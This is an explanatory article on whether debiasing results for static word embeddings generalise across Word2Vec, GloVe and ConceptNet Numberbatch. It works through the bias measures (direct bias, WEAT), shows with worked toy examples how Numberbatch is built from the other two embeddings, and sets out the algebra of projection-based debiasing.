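# Whether debiasing results hold across Word2Vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch embeddings

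## What are static word embeddings, and what does it mean to debias them?

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one vector, a list of numbers, that stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Language software uses these vectors in place of words because words with related meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. Researchers often use three sets of these vectors: Word2Vec, from Google in 2013; GloVe, from Stanford University in 2014; and ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines vectors learned from text with a graph of stated facts about words.

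Word vectors reproduce stereotypes in the text they are trained on. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses arithmetic on Word2Vec vectors to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" and gets "homemaker". Debiasing an embedding means editing the trained vectors to weaken such associations while leaving the useful relations between words unchanged. Researchers who propose a debiasing method often test it on several embeddings and conclude that it works in general.

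Static vectors are older than contextual models such as BERT, introduced by Google researchers in 2018, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. Static vectors are still in use, however. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors have no entry for words such as "covid". They name three uses for static vectors: settings with few resources, models that must run with little computation, and work on interpretability. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, also note that static vectors need little computation, and add that many language tasks still rely on them. Researchers can also apply techniques developed for static vectors to newer models. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, projected profession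 words from a Dutch BERT model onto a gender direction, as earlier researchers had done with static vectors. They found that an explicit "she", in a sentence such as "She is a plumber", did not reliably move the profession to the female side.

### Length, cosine and analogy

Commonly used vectors have 300 numbers each, and the individual numbers rarely have a readable meaning. An invented table with three numbers per word can show the arithmetic. The first number stands for gender, the second for being a person, and the third separates royalty from ordinary work.

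| Word | Vector | Length | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| woman | (−1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| king | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| queen | (−1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| engineer | (1, 4, −8) | 9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| carpenter | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
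| nurse | (−1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| librarian | (−2, 6, −9) | 11 | 0.41 | 0.57 | −0.16 |

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so "king" has length $\sqrt{1+4+4}=3$. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For "king" and "queen" it is $(-1+4+4)/9=0.78$. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine, and many researchers first rescale every vector to length 1 so that the cosine equals the dot product. A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine to it. The release page for Google's *word2vec* software lists Spain (0.68), Belgium (0.67) and the Netherlands (0.65) as the nearest to France.

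Differences between vectors also carry information. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced a test of this property with 19,544 analogy questions. In the toy table, king − man + woman gives (−1, 2, 2), which is exactly the vector for "queen". In a real table, the result falls between words, so the program returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it.

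Two scoring rules affect what an analogy score means. First, the search skips the words in the question, because otherwise the best match is very often one of them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note. Second, Mikolov and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so a synonym counted as a mistake.

### How Word2Vec and GloVe arrive at their vectors

Word2Vec learns by prediction. In its skip-gram version, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out in full, the program moves through a text of $T$ words and uses each word to predict the words up to $c$ places on either side. Training adjusts the vectors to maximise the average log probability of the words that really occur there:

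$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\;\sum_{0<|j|\le c}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the given word and $j$ the distance to a neighbour, negative for words to the left. Each word has two vectors during training, $v$ for its role as the given word and $v'$ for its role as the predicted one. Computing the probability exactly would mean a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, which can run to millions of words. Negative sampling avoids the sum by replacing each log probability with

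$$\log\sigma(v'_{O}\cdot v_{I})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{w_i\sim P_n}\big[\log\sigma(-v'_{w_i}\cdot v_{I})\big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $I$ is the given word and $O$ the word observed near it. The first term grows as the dot product of a pair seen together grows. The second grows as the dot products with $k$ randomly drawn words shrink. The random draws follow word frequency raised to the power 3/4, a choice that Mikolov and colleagues made because it beat the alternatives they tried.

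The Word2Vec file that most researchers download holds 300-dimensional vectors for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Google probably trained them with continuous bag of words, which predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, rather than with skip-gram. The data documentation at Cultural Cartography quotes Mikolov as saying this. The settings were a window of five words and three negative samples.

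GloVe starts from counts. Let $X_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$ in the whole corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, observed that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities themselves. "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. For "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish the two, the ratio is close to 1. Ratios become differences once one takes logarithms, so they fitted dot products to log counts by weighted least squares:

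$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\big(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\tilde w_j$ is a separate vector for word $j$ in its role as context, and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are constants that account for how common each word is. The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so rare and noisy pairs don't count too much. Pairs that never occur together have weight zero.

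Word2Vec and GloVe fit the same kind of data but penalize errors differently. Pennington and colleagues grouped the identical terms in the exact skip-gram objective and showed that, like GloVe's objective, it depends on the corpus only through the co-occurrence counts $X_{ij}$. Agreement between Word2Vec and GloVe therefore supports a general claim less strongly than agreement between two unrelated methods would.

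"GloVe" also refers to several files of word vectors. Bias research usually uses 300-dimensional vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large public crawl of the web. The download page for Stanford NLP Group's *GloVe* offers two versions of these, one trained on 42 billion lowercased words and one trained on 840 billion words with capitals kept. It also offers vectors trained on Wikipedia, newswire and Twitter.

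### From word counts to stereotypes

GloVe's objective makes it easy to see where a gender stereotype comes from. When the fit is good, $w_i\cdot\tilde w_k+b_i+\tilde b_k\approx\log X_{ik}$. Write this once for "he" and once for "she", with the same context word $k$, and subtract:

$$(w_{he}-w_{she})\cdot\tilde w_k\approx\log\frac{X_{he,k}}{X_{she,k}}-(b_{he}-b_{she})$$

The last bracket is the same for every $k$, so the line from "she" to "he" orders context words by how much more often they occur near "he" than near "she". A word that occurs eight times as often near "he" is $\log 8\approx 2.1$ further along the line than a word that is equally common near both. An embedding therefore links engineers with men if the text mentions engineers more often near "he" than near "she", even if no sentence says that engineers are men.

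How often two words appear together can be a misleading guide to how close their vectors are. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since people tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the one they expect. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". A word's vector depends on all the words that appear near it, so two words that share many neighbours end up close together even if they rarely appear together.

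Some of what the vectors pick up in this way is accurate. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) measured how strongly the GloVe vectors for 50 occupation words were associated with female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in United States labour statistics. The main argument against debiasing everywhere is that it also removes accurate information that some applications could use. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept this for special cases but still recommend erring on the side of neutrality, because software built on the vectors can amplify the patterns in them.

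### The gender direction and direct bias

A bias direction is a direction in the vector space that is assumed to represent a social distinction. The simplest estimate is the difference between two word vectors, such as she − he. Single pairs are noisy because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the ten differences. One component explained much more of the variance than the others, whereas with ten random vectors the explained variance declines gradually from one component to the next. That component, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction $g$.

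In the toy table, man − woman and king − queen are both (2, 0, 0), so $g=(1,0,0)$ accounts for both differences completely. The differences between real pairs vary more. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component captured about 48 per cent of the variance among their gender pairs, and that it took ten components to pass 93 per cent.

Direct bias is the average size of the component that supposedly neutral words have along this direction. For a set $N$ of such words,

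$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets the strictness of the measure. With $c=1$ the measure is the average absolute cosine, and with $c=0$ any nonzero cosine counts as 1. The four occupations in the toy table have cosines with $g$ of 0.11, 0.33, −0.33 and −0.18, which gives a direct bias of 0.24 with $c=1$. On the Google News vectors, with 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained 0.08 and described the gender component of many occupation words as substantial. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so 0.08 is less than twice what chance would give, although a few occupations could have much larger values than the average.

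The measure also depends on which words one decides should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They treated all other words as neutral. Their hard debiasing removes the gender component from the neutral words and makes the two words of a pair such as grandmother–grandfather equally distant from every neutral word. They tested it by showing crowd workers the 150 strongest she–he analogies. A majority of workers judged 19 per cent of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 per cent. All these scores come from one embedding, the Google News file.

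### The Word Embedding Association Test

Direct bias needs an estimated direction. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, does without one. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. It takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of a single word is the difference between its average similarity to each attribute set:

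$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The test statistic adds up these associations over $X$ and subtracts the sum over $Y$. The effect size compares the two averages and divides by the spread among all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

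In this example, $X$ is engineer and carpenter, $Y$ is nurse and librarian, $A$ is "man" and $B$ is "woman". The associations, listed in the last column of the toy table, are 0.10 and 0.30 for $X$ and −0.30 and −0.16 for $Y$. Their averages are 0.20 and −0.23, a gap of 0.429. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.231, gives a $d$ of 1.86.

To compute the p-value, the test splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and finds how often the gap is larger than in the original split. Four target words allow only six splits, far too few for a meaningful test. Sixteen words, eight in each group, allow 12,870.

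Caliskan and colleagues used eight male and eight female first names as targets, with career words and family words as attributes. In GloVe, the male names were more strongly associated with career words than the female names were, with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001. A test comparing science and arts words with male and female terms gave an effect size of 1.24.

This kind of effect size measures how cleanly two groups separate, not how strong the associations are. If an edit shrank all four associations in the toy case to a tenth of their size, the gap and the spread would shrink by the same factor and $d$ would still be 1.86. The effect size cannot exceed 2, so values like 1.81 are near the maximum. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

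### What "the result holds across embeddings" can mean

Before debiasing, Word2Vec and GloVe carry much the same gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupation words along the she–he line in both embeddings and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Caliskan and colleagues found 0.86 with their own measure, and every one of their tests also gave a large and significant effect in Word2Vec. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports similar patterns in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and Twitter. These similarities do not guarantee that the embeddings will respond to debiasing in the same way.

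When researchers write that a debiasing result holds across embeddings, they may mean only that bias falls in every family. That would be true even if the effect size dropped from 1.8 to 0.2 in one family and from 1.8 to 1.7 in another. A stronger claim is that bias falls by a similar amount in each family, which someone would need to know to predict the effect on an untested embedding. Researchers could also mean that the method that works best on one family works best on the others. This is useful for choosing between methods, and it can be true even when the amounts differ widely.

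Whether a debiasing result holds across embeddings can also depend on how bias is measured. When Kresin and colleagues removed the first gender component from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, direct bias dropped to nearly zero in all three, but WEAT scores changed less, and differently in each.

Kocadag and colleagues chose Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch because using three families of embeddings allows "model-agnostic conclusions", but their ranking of three debiasing methods did not hold across all three families. They scored each method by the share of analogies the edited vectors still complete with an accepted answer, which measures usefulness rather than bias. On vectors that combine a gender and a race, partial projection came last in Word2Vec, with 2.0 per cent against 3.0 for linear projection and 3.1 for subtraction. It also came last in GloVe, but in Numberbatch it came second and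 subtraction came last.

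## Is Numberbatch an independent third case?

Numberbatch is not independent of Word2Vec and GloVe. Its makers at the text-analysis company Luminoso built it partly from the published Word2Vec and GloVe vectors, and since April 2017 they have also debiased it before release. Results from all three families therefore support a general conclusion less well than they would if the families were independent.

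### Adding a graph to word vectors

ConceptNet is a graph of statements about words. Each statement, or edge, joins two terms by a relation, as in (dog, HasA, tail), and carries a weight. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a version with over 21 million edges and over 8 million terms. Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of the edges. Others come from expert resources such as WordNet, online games that collect common knowledge, and Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered everyday facts from the public.

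Speer and colleagues combine this graph with word vectors by retrofitting, which means moving existing vectors so that linked words end up closer together. Retrofitting needs only the finished vectors, not the text behind them. If $\hat q_i$ is the original vector of word $i$ and $q_i$ its new one, the cost for that word is

$$C_i=\alpha_i\,\|\hat q_i-q_i\|^2+\sum_{j\in N(i)}\beta_{ij}\,\|q_j-q_i\|^2$$

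Here $N(i)$ is the set of words that the graph links to word $i$. Retrofitting looks for the new vectors with the smallest total cost over all words. The first term is a penalty for moving a word away from its original position, and $\alpha_i$ sets its strength. The second is a penalty for distance from the word's neighbours in the graph, with $\beta_{ij}$ set by the weight of the edge. If the neighbours stay fixed, $C_i$ is smallest at a weighted average:

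$$q_i=\frac{\alpha_i\hat q_i+\sum_j\beta_{ij}q_j}{\alpha_i+\sum_j\beta_{ij}}$$

A program can repeat this averaging over all the words until the vectors stop changing.

In the toy table, "nurse" is (−1, 2, −2) and has a cosine of −0.33 with the gender direction. Suppose the graph links it to an ungendered word, "worker", with the vector (0, 2, −2), and both weights are 1. One averaging step moves "nurse" to (−0.5, 2, −2), and the cosine becomes −0.17. If the graph linked "nurse" to "woman" instead, the average would be (−1, 2, −1) and the cosine would become −0.41. So retrofitting can weaken or strengthen a stereotype, depending on which words the graph links.

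Many terms in the graph, including most of the foreign words, have no text-based vector. Speer and colleagues set $\alpha_i=0$ for these terms, so only their neighbours determine their vectors. They call this method expanded retrofitting. A new word linked only to "nurse" and "woman" would start at their average, (−1, 2, −1), and take on their full gender component.

Retrofitting also tends to pull all vectors towards highly connected terms such as "person". To keep words distinguishable, Speer and colleagues subtract the mean vector after retrofitting and rescale every vector to length 1. Subtracting the mean changes the cosines between words, which can affect bias scores that average cosines.

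### Word2Vec and GloVe inside Numberbatch

ConceptNet's *Word Embeddings* describes a method that "glues together multiple sources of vectors, using ConceptNet as the glue". The two main sources are the Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News and the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of Common Crawl, both of which bias researchers also use.

Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017) describe the merging process in more detail in *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*. They first remove terms with fewer than three edges, phrases of four or more words, and edges for negative relations such as Antonym from the graph. Removing the Antonym edges matters for gender, because an edge marking "man" and "woman" as opposites would otherwise pull the two words together. They then retrofit the Word2Vec and GloVe vectors separately and join the two vectors for each word, giving 600 numbers per word. If one source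 has no vector for a word, they fill its half with zeros. Finally, they reduce the 600 numbers to 300 with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

The side-by-side step shows how directly Numberbatch inherits from its sources. Suppose each word $u$ has a vector $u_W$ from Word2Vec and a vector $u_G$ from GloVe, both retrofitted and both of length 1. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products of their halves, and each joined vector has length $\sqrt2$, so

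$$\cos(u,v)=\tfrac12\big[\cos(u_W,v_W)+\cos(u_G,v_G)\big]$$

A word's WEAT association is a difference between average cosines, so in the joined table it is exactly the mean of the associations in the two halves. If "engineer" leans male by 0.10 in one half and 0.06 in the other, it leans male by 0.08 in the joined table. This equality no longer holds exactly after compression, which discards half of the dimensions and reweights the rest, but a stereotype that both halves share will usually remain after the merger.

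Later releases add a third set of text-based vectors, which Luminoso made from film and television subtitles with fastText, a Facebook program that also learns from parts of words. Speer and Lowry-Duda had tried an earlier form of subtitle data, which raised their score in a word-similarity contest from 0.743 to 0.759, and planned to include it in the next release. ConceptNet's notes on release 17.06 list the fastText vectors as new and describe them as a source of real-world usage for non-English words. Word2Vec and GloVe therefore probably remain the main text sources for English.

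### What agreement among the three is worth

If a debiasing method works on Word2Vec and GloVe, success on Numberbatch also shows that it works after retrofitting, merging and compression, which is useful to anyone who wants to debias Numberbatch. It adds much less evidence that the method would work on vectors learned from other text, because Numberbatch takes most of its English text data from the same Word2Vec and GloVe files.

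Disagreement between Numberbatch and the other two embeddings is more informative than agreement. Kocadag and colleagues found a different ranking of debiasing methods in Numberbatch than in Word2Vec and GloVe, even though Numberbatch contains both. Unless the difference is noise, it must come from something Numberbatch's makers added or changed when they built it.

Speer and colleagues also made ConceptNet-PPMI, a set of vectors that would be a more independent third case because it contains no Word2Vec or GloVe vectors. They treated the terms linked to a word in ConceptNet as its context, instead of the words around it in a text. They scored each pair of terms by how much more strongly the graph links them than chance would predict, set negative scores to zero, and compressed the table of scores to 300 dimensions. Success on ConceptNet-PPMI would show that a debiasing method can work on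 vectors from a different kind of data.

### The debiasing step in the build

Numberbatch 17.04, released in April 2017, was the first debiased version. Its developers adapted the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and extended it from gender to ethnicity and religion. They explain the procedure in the release announcement, on the same blog page as ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*.

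To reduce gender bias, Numberbatch's developers first classify words by whether a gender distinction is appropriate, using crowd workers' judgments collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The distinction is appropriate for "mother" and "father" but not for "homemaker" and "programmer". They then adjust the vectors of words in the second group so that the gender distinction is zero. For ethnicity and religion, where they had no comparable judgments, they aim instead to remove the correlation between words for groups of people and words with positive or negative sentiment.

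ConceptNet's plots of gendered words before and after the debiasing step show the inappropriate distinctions falling to nearly zero. Its makers say the step lowers accuracy on word-relatedness tests by about 1 per cent, a drop much smaller than the error bars.

This changes what a "before debiasing" score means. For Word2Vec and GloVe, it describes the vectors as trained. For Numberbatch 17.04 or later, it describes vectors that have already been debiased once, and the "after" score describes vectors debiased twice. Suppose a bias score falls from 1.0 to 0.2 in GloVe and from 0.3 to 0.2 in Numberbatch. The reduction is 80 per cent in GloVe and 33 per cent in Numberbatch, yet both end equally biased on that measure. The smaller reduction would not show that the method works less well on Numberbatch, because there was less bias left to remove.

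Debiasing Numberbatch a second time can still remove some bias. A researcher who estimates a gender direction from different word pairs will get a slightly different direction from the one its makers used, and words can still have a component along it. For religion, the makers targeted sentiment, so associations with other kinds of words could remain largely unchanged.

### The makers' bias tests

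The makers check each build with a program, ConceptNet's *bias.py*, which covers gender, ethnicity, first names and religious beliefs. The gender test uses 38 word pairs that crowd workers had judged stereotyped, such as nanny–chauffeur and interior designer–architect. With $f$ for the stereotypically female word of a pair, $m$ for the stereotypically male one, and $a$ for a direction running from male words to female words, the score is the average over all pairs of

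$$\cos(f-m,\;a)$$

The score is zero if the pairs lean neither way on average. In the toy table, the pair nurse–engineer scores 0.30.

The other tests compare several groups at once. For each stereotype word $t$, such as "criminal" or "genius", the program finds the group $k$ with the highest similarity and subtracts the average over all groups:

$$b(t)=\max_k\cos(k,t)-\operatorname{mean}_k\cos(k,t)$$

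If "criminal" has a cosine of 0.3 with one group, 0.1 with a second and 0 with two others, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The program centres the group vectors and the stereotype vectors before computing these scores, then averages $b(t)$ over all the stereotype words. The makers point out that this score, unlike the gender score, cannot realistically reach zero, because even random differences between groups make it positive.

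One ethnicity test uses a long list of ethnicities and nationalities, and the other uses 15 broad terms such as "Asian" and "Hispanic". The name test uses four sets of 30 first names, typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people, and represents each set by a single vector. The belief test compares words for religious groups with nine words such as "honest", "violent" and "terror".

The makers exclude from the tests the gender pairs and stereotype words they used for debiasing, which guards against a method that fixes only those words. But the tests take their male and female words, their long list of ethnicities and their list of beliefs from the debiasing code. A good score therefore shows that the correction extends to new stereotypes, but is weaker evidence that it extends to new words for the same groups. The test of names comes closer to measuring this, since its name lists are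 separate.

### Names and sentiment in the three families

The makers also compared the three families directly in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative words by their vectors, then applied it to first names from the same four groups. With GloVe vectors, "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47, although neither sentence expresses sentiment.

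They measured the overall difference with an F-statistic, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. A lower value means the groups differ less.

| Embedding | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 42 billion words | 95.0% | 13.04 | 0.00000013 |
| Word2Vec, Google News | 94.3% | 15.57 | 0.0000000074 |
| Numberbatch 17.04b | 97.5% | 3.81 | 0.012 |

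The difference between groups is much smaller in Numberbatch, and the classifier is also slightly more accurate. But with a p-value of 0.012, a difference this large would still be unusual if the groups did not differ. Numberbatch's makers themselves say the problem "isn't completely solved".

The comparison is not an independent test of the method, because the makers of Numberbatch use the same name data to check for bias during the build. It also uses GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words, whereas Numberbatch was built from the 840-billion-word version, so the figures do not show how much bias the build removed from its GloVe input.

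### Two explanations for the lower bias

Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, also found less bias in Numberbatch than in Word2Vec or GloVe, in the sentiment of words for nationalities and religions. They write that earlier work had shown Numberbatch to be less biased "due to the mixture of curated corpora used for training", and add that it mixes models like GloVe and Word2Vec, "creating fairer word embeddings". The earlier work they cite is the Numberbatch makers' own announcement of release 17.04, in which the makers credit the debiasing step. Sweeney and Najafian do not mention that step or state which release they tested.

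Mixing alone is a weak explanation because it averages the associations in the two sources, as the calculation for joined vectors shows. Averaging can cancel quirks that point in opposite directions, but the strength of a stereotype that both sources share will fall between its strengths in the two sources, not below both.

Curated data could help more, since dictionary edges may link an occupation to its tasks and tools rather than to the gender of the people who usually do it. But the public contributed part of the graph, and some of those contributions were prejudiced or malicious. ConceptNet's *Changelog* (2019) records that the developers removed vandalism from the Open Mind Common Sense data in 2016 and filtered out harmful statements in 2017.

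The debiasing step has the most direct evidence, at least for gender, because the makers plotted the same words before and after debiasing. For nationality and religion, the published comparisons set finished Numberbatch vectors against Word2Vec and GloVe, so the graph, the merger and the debiasing step could all have contributed to any difference in bias. The makers cite Sweeney and Najafian's result as independent support for their vectors. It supports the claim that Numberbatch is less biased on that measure, but it does not show that the debiasing step is the reason.

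The makers do not present the step as a full solution. In the notes on ConceptNet release 19.08, they agree with critics who call algorithmic debiasing "insufficient to solve the problem". In a later post, Luminoso calls the term "de-biasing" "somewhat overpromising" because no algorithm can turn flawed human data into objective output.

### Releases of Numberbatch

The makers recalculate the vectors for every version of ConceptNet, and the published releases differ in ways that affect bias research.

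| Release | Debiased in the build? | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| 16.09 | No | The version in Speer and colleagues' paper |
| 17.02 | No | Updates made for the SemEval contest |
| 17.04 | Yes | First debiased release; faulty English-only file, replaced by 17.04b |
| 17.06 | Yes | Repaired vectors for some words without text data; harmful statements filtered from the graph |
| 19.08 | Yes | Newer graph (ConceptNet 5.7); vectors for many more word forms |

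ConceptNet currently recommends release 19.08 of Numberbatch. Its developers still combine the inputs (the ConceptNet graph, Word2Vec, GloVe and the subtitle vectors) using a variation on retrofitting, then debias the result. They also added a step called propagation, which computes vectors in advance for more words, especially inflected forms of known words. The download page refers readers to Speer and colleagues' paper for the method, and that paper describes subtracting the mean in release 16.09. Neither the page nor the release notes says whether release 19.08 still does this, so a researcher whose bias score depends on centring should check the file itself.

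The two releases from early 2017 show why the version number matters. According to an older copy of ConceptNet's download page, 17.02 has the SemEval updates "but not the de-biasing", so unlike 17.04, it can serve as an untreated baseline. ConceptNet's *Bugfix* explains that an export error attached the wrong English words to the vectors in the original English-only file of 17.04, which made the data meaningless, although the multilingual file was correct. A bias score from the English-only file would describe randomly matched words and vectors, and readers could not detect this if a paper named its source only as "Numberbatch".

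## What does the same debiasing operation do to different vectors?

The same formula can remove most of a stereotype in one embedding but barely change or even reverse it in another. The outcome depends on the size of the words' components along the bias direction and, for most methods, on the lengths of the vectors. Other results are the same in every embedding because the formula guarantees them, so they are not evidence that a method works in general.

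Researchers who compared Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch used six debiasing methods between them. Kocadag and colleagues tested subtraction, linear projection and partial projection. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, tested hard debiasing, conceptor debiasing and SoftWEAT on religious bias.

| Method | What it does | Words it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Takes the bias direction itself away from each vector | All |
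| Linear projection | Removes each word's component along the direction | All |
| Partial projection | Removes part of that component, depending on the rest of the vector | All |
| Hard debiasing | Removes the component from neutral words and balances sets such as man–woman | Neutral words and the words in the sets |
| Conceptor debiasing | Shrinks many directions by different amounts | All |
| SoftWEAT | Shifts a group's words away from stereotyped words | The group's words and their near neighbours |

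### Estimating the direction

A direction found in Word2Vec has no meaning in GloVe, because the 300 dimensions of the two embeddings do not correspond. Researchers therefore reuse the list of word pairs and estimate a new direction from it in each embedding. Dev and Phillips, in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, put the differences between paired words into a matrix and take its top singular vector, which captures more of their combined squared length than any other direction. They also tried subtracting the average vector of ten male names from that of ten common female names. In their GloVe vectors the two estimates had a cosine of 0.809, so even within one embedding the direction depends on the choice of words.

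Longer difference vectors affect the resulting direction more than shorter ones unless the researcher rescales them. Standard principal component analysis also first subtracts the mean, which is a mistake if all the differences point the same way. In the toy table, man − woman and king − queen are identical, so subtracting their mean leaves only zeros and removes the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by measuring each word from the midpoint of its own pair, which gives two opposite vectors per pair. Kocadag and colleagues apply principal component analysis to one-way differences such as "genuine" minus "fake", so their directions depend on whether their software subtracted the mean.

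### Linear projection always gives zero

For a word vector $w$ and a bias direction $g$ of length 1, linear projection is

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector's component along $g$ is

$$w'\cdot g=w\cdot g-(w\cdot g)(g\cdot g)=0$$

because $g\cdot g=1$. Nothing in this calculation depends on the text or the training method. If three embeddings all have zero direct bias along $g$ after projection, that is one algebraic fact and not three findings. The near-zero direct bias that Kresin and colleagues found in GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText is an example.

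This formula works only if the direction has length 1. With the unscaled direction man − woman, or (2, 0, 0), it would move "man" from (1, 2, 0) to (−3, 2, 0), making the first coordinate −3 instead of 0. The formula in WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, the guide to a software package for bias research, divides by $g\cdot g$, so it works with a direction of any length.

The guarantee covers only the direction removed. Dev and Phillips estimated one direction from word pairs and another from names. If a word has a component of 0.3 along both, removing the word-pair direction leaves 0.3 − 0.809 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06 along the name direction. If the word had 0.3 along the name direction and nothing along the word-pair direction, the whole 0.3 would remain.

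Removing two directions one after the other can also partly undo the first removal. Kocadag and colleagues use warmth and competence, the two dimensions of stereotypes in social psychology's Stereotype Content Model. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 in some embedding, and a word still has a component of 0.3 along competence after warmth is removed. Removing competence then gives the word a component of −0.15 along warmth. To bring both components to zero, a researcher has to replace the two directions with two perpendicular ones in the same plane.

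Removing the direction also leaves any differences between paired words that lie outside it. Dev and Phillips expect "he" and "she" to end up in almost the same place, but "man" and "woman" only close together, because "man" has more other uses. The first component captured only about half of the variance among Kresin and colleagues' gender pairs, so removing it would leave roughly half of the squared difference between paired words. The remaining difference can still produce a WEAT effect. Algebra does not determine its size, so comparing it across embeddings can provide real evidence.

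### How projection changes similarities

Linear projection also changes the cosines between words. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine $s$ and components $c_1$ and $c_2$ along $g$. Their dot product is the sum of $c_1c_2$ and the dot product of the parts at right angles to $g$, so those parts have a dot product of $s-c_1c_2$. By Pythagoras, their lengths are $\sqrt{1-c_1^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-c_2^2}$. The cosine after projection is therefore

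$$s'=\frac{s-c_1c_2}{\sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}}$$

| Cosine before | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.435 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.495 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.497 |
| 0.46 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.548 |

Projection makes two words less similar if they lean the same way along the bias direction by similar amounts, and more similar if they lean opposite ways. This can change the order of a word's neighbours. Suppose a word has a component of 0.4 along the bias direction. One neighbour has a cosine of 0.50 with it and a component of 0.3, and another has a cosine of 0.46 and a component of −0.1. After projection, the first cosine falls to 0.435 and the second rises to 0.548, so the second neighbour is now closer.

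For small components, the change in the cosine is approximately

$$s'-s\approx\frac{s\,(c_1^2+c_2^2)}{2}-c_1c_2$$

Halving both components makes the change about a quarter as large. Removing components of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News vectors, changes a cosine of 0.5 by only 0.003. In any embedding with components this small, removing a single direction will leave most neighbourhoods intact simply because the cosines change so little.

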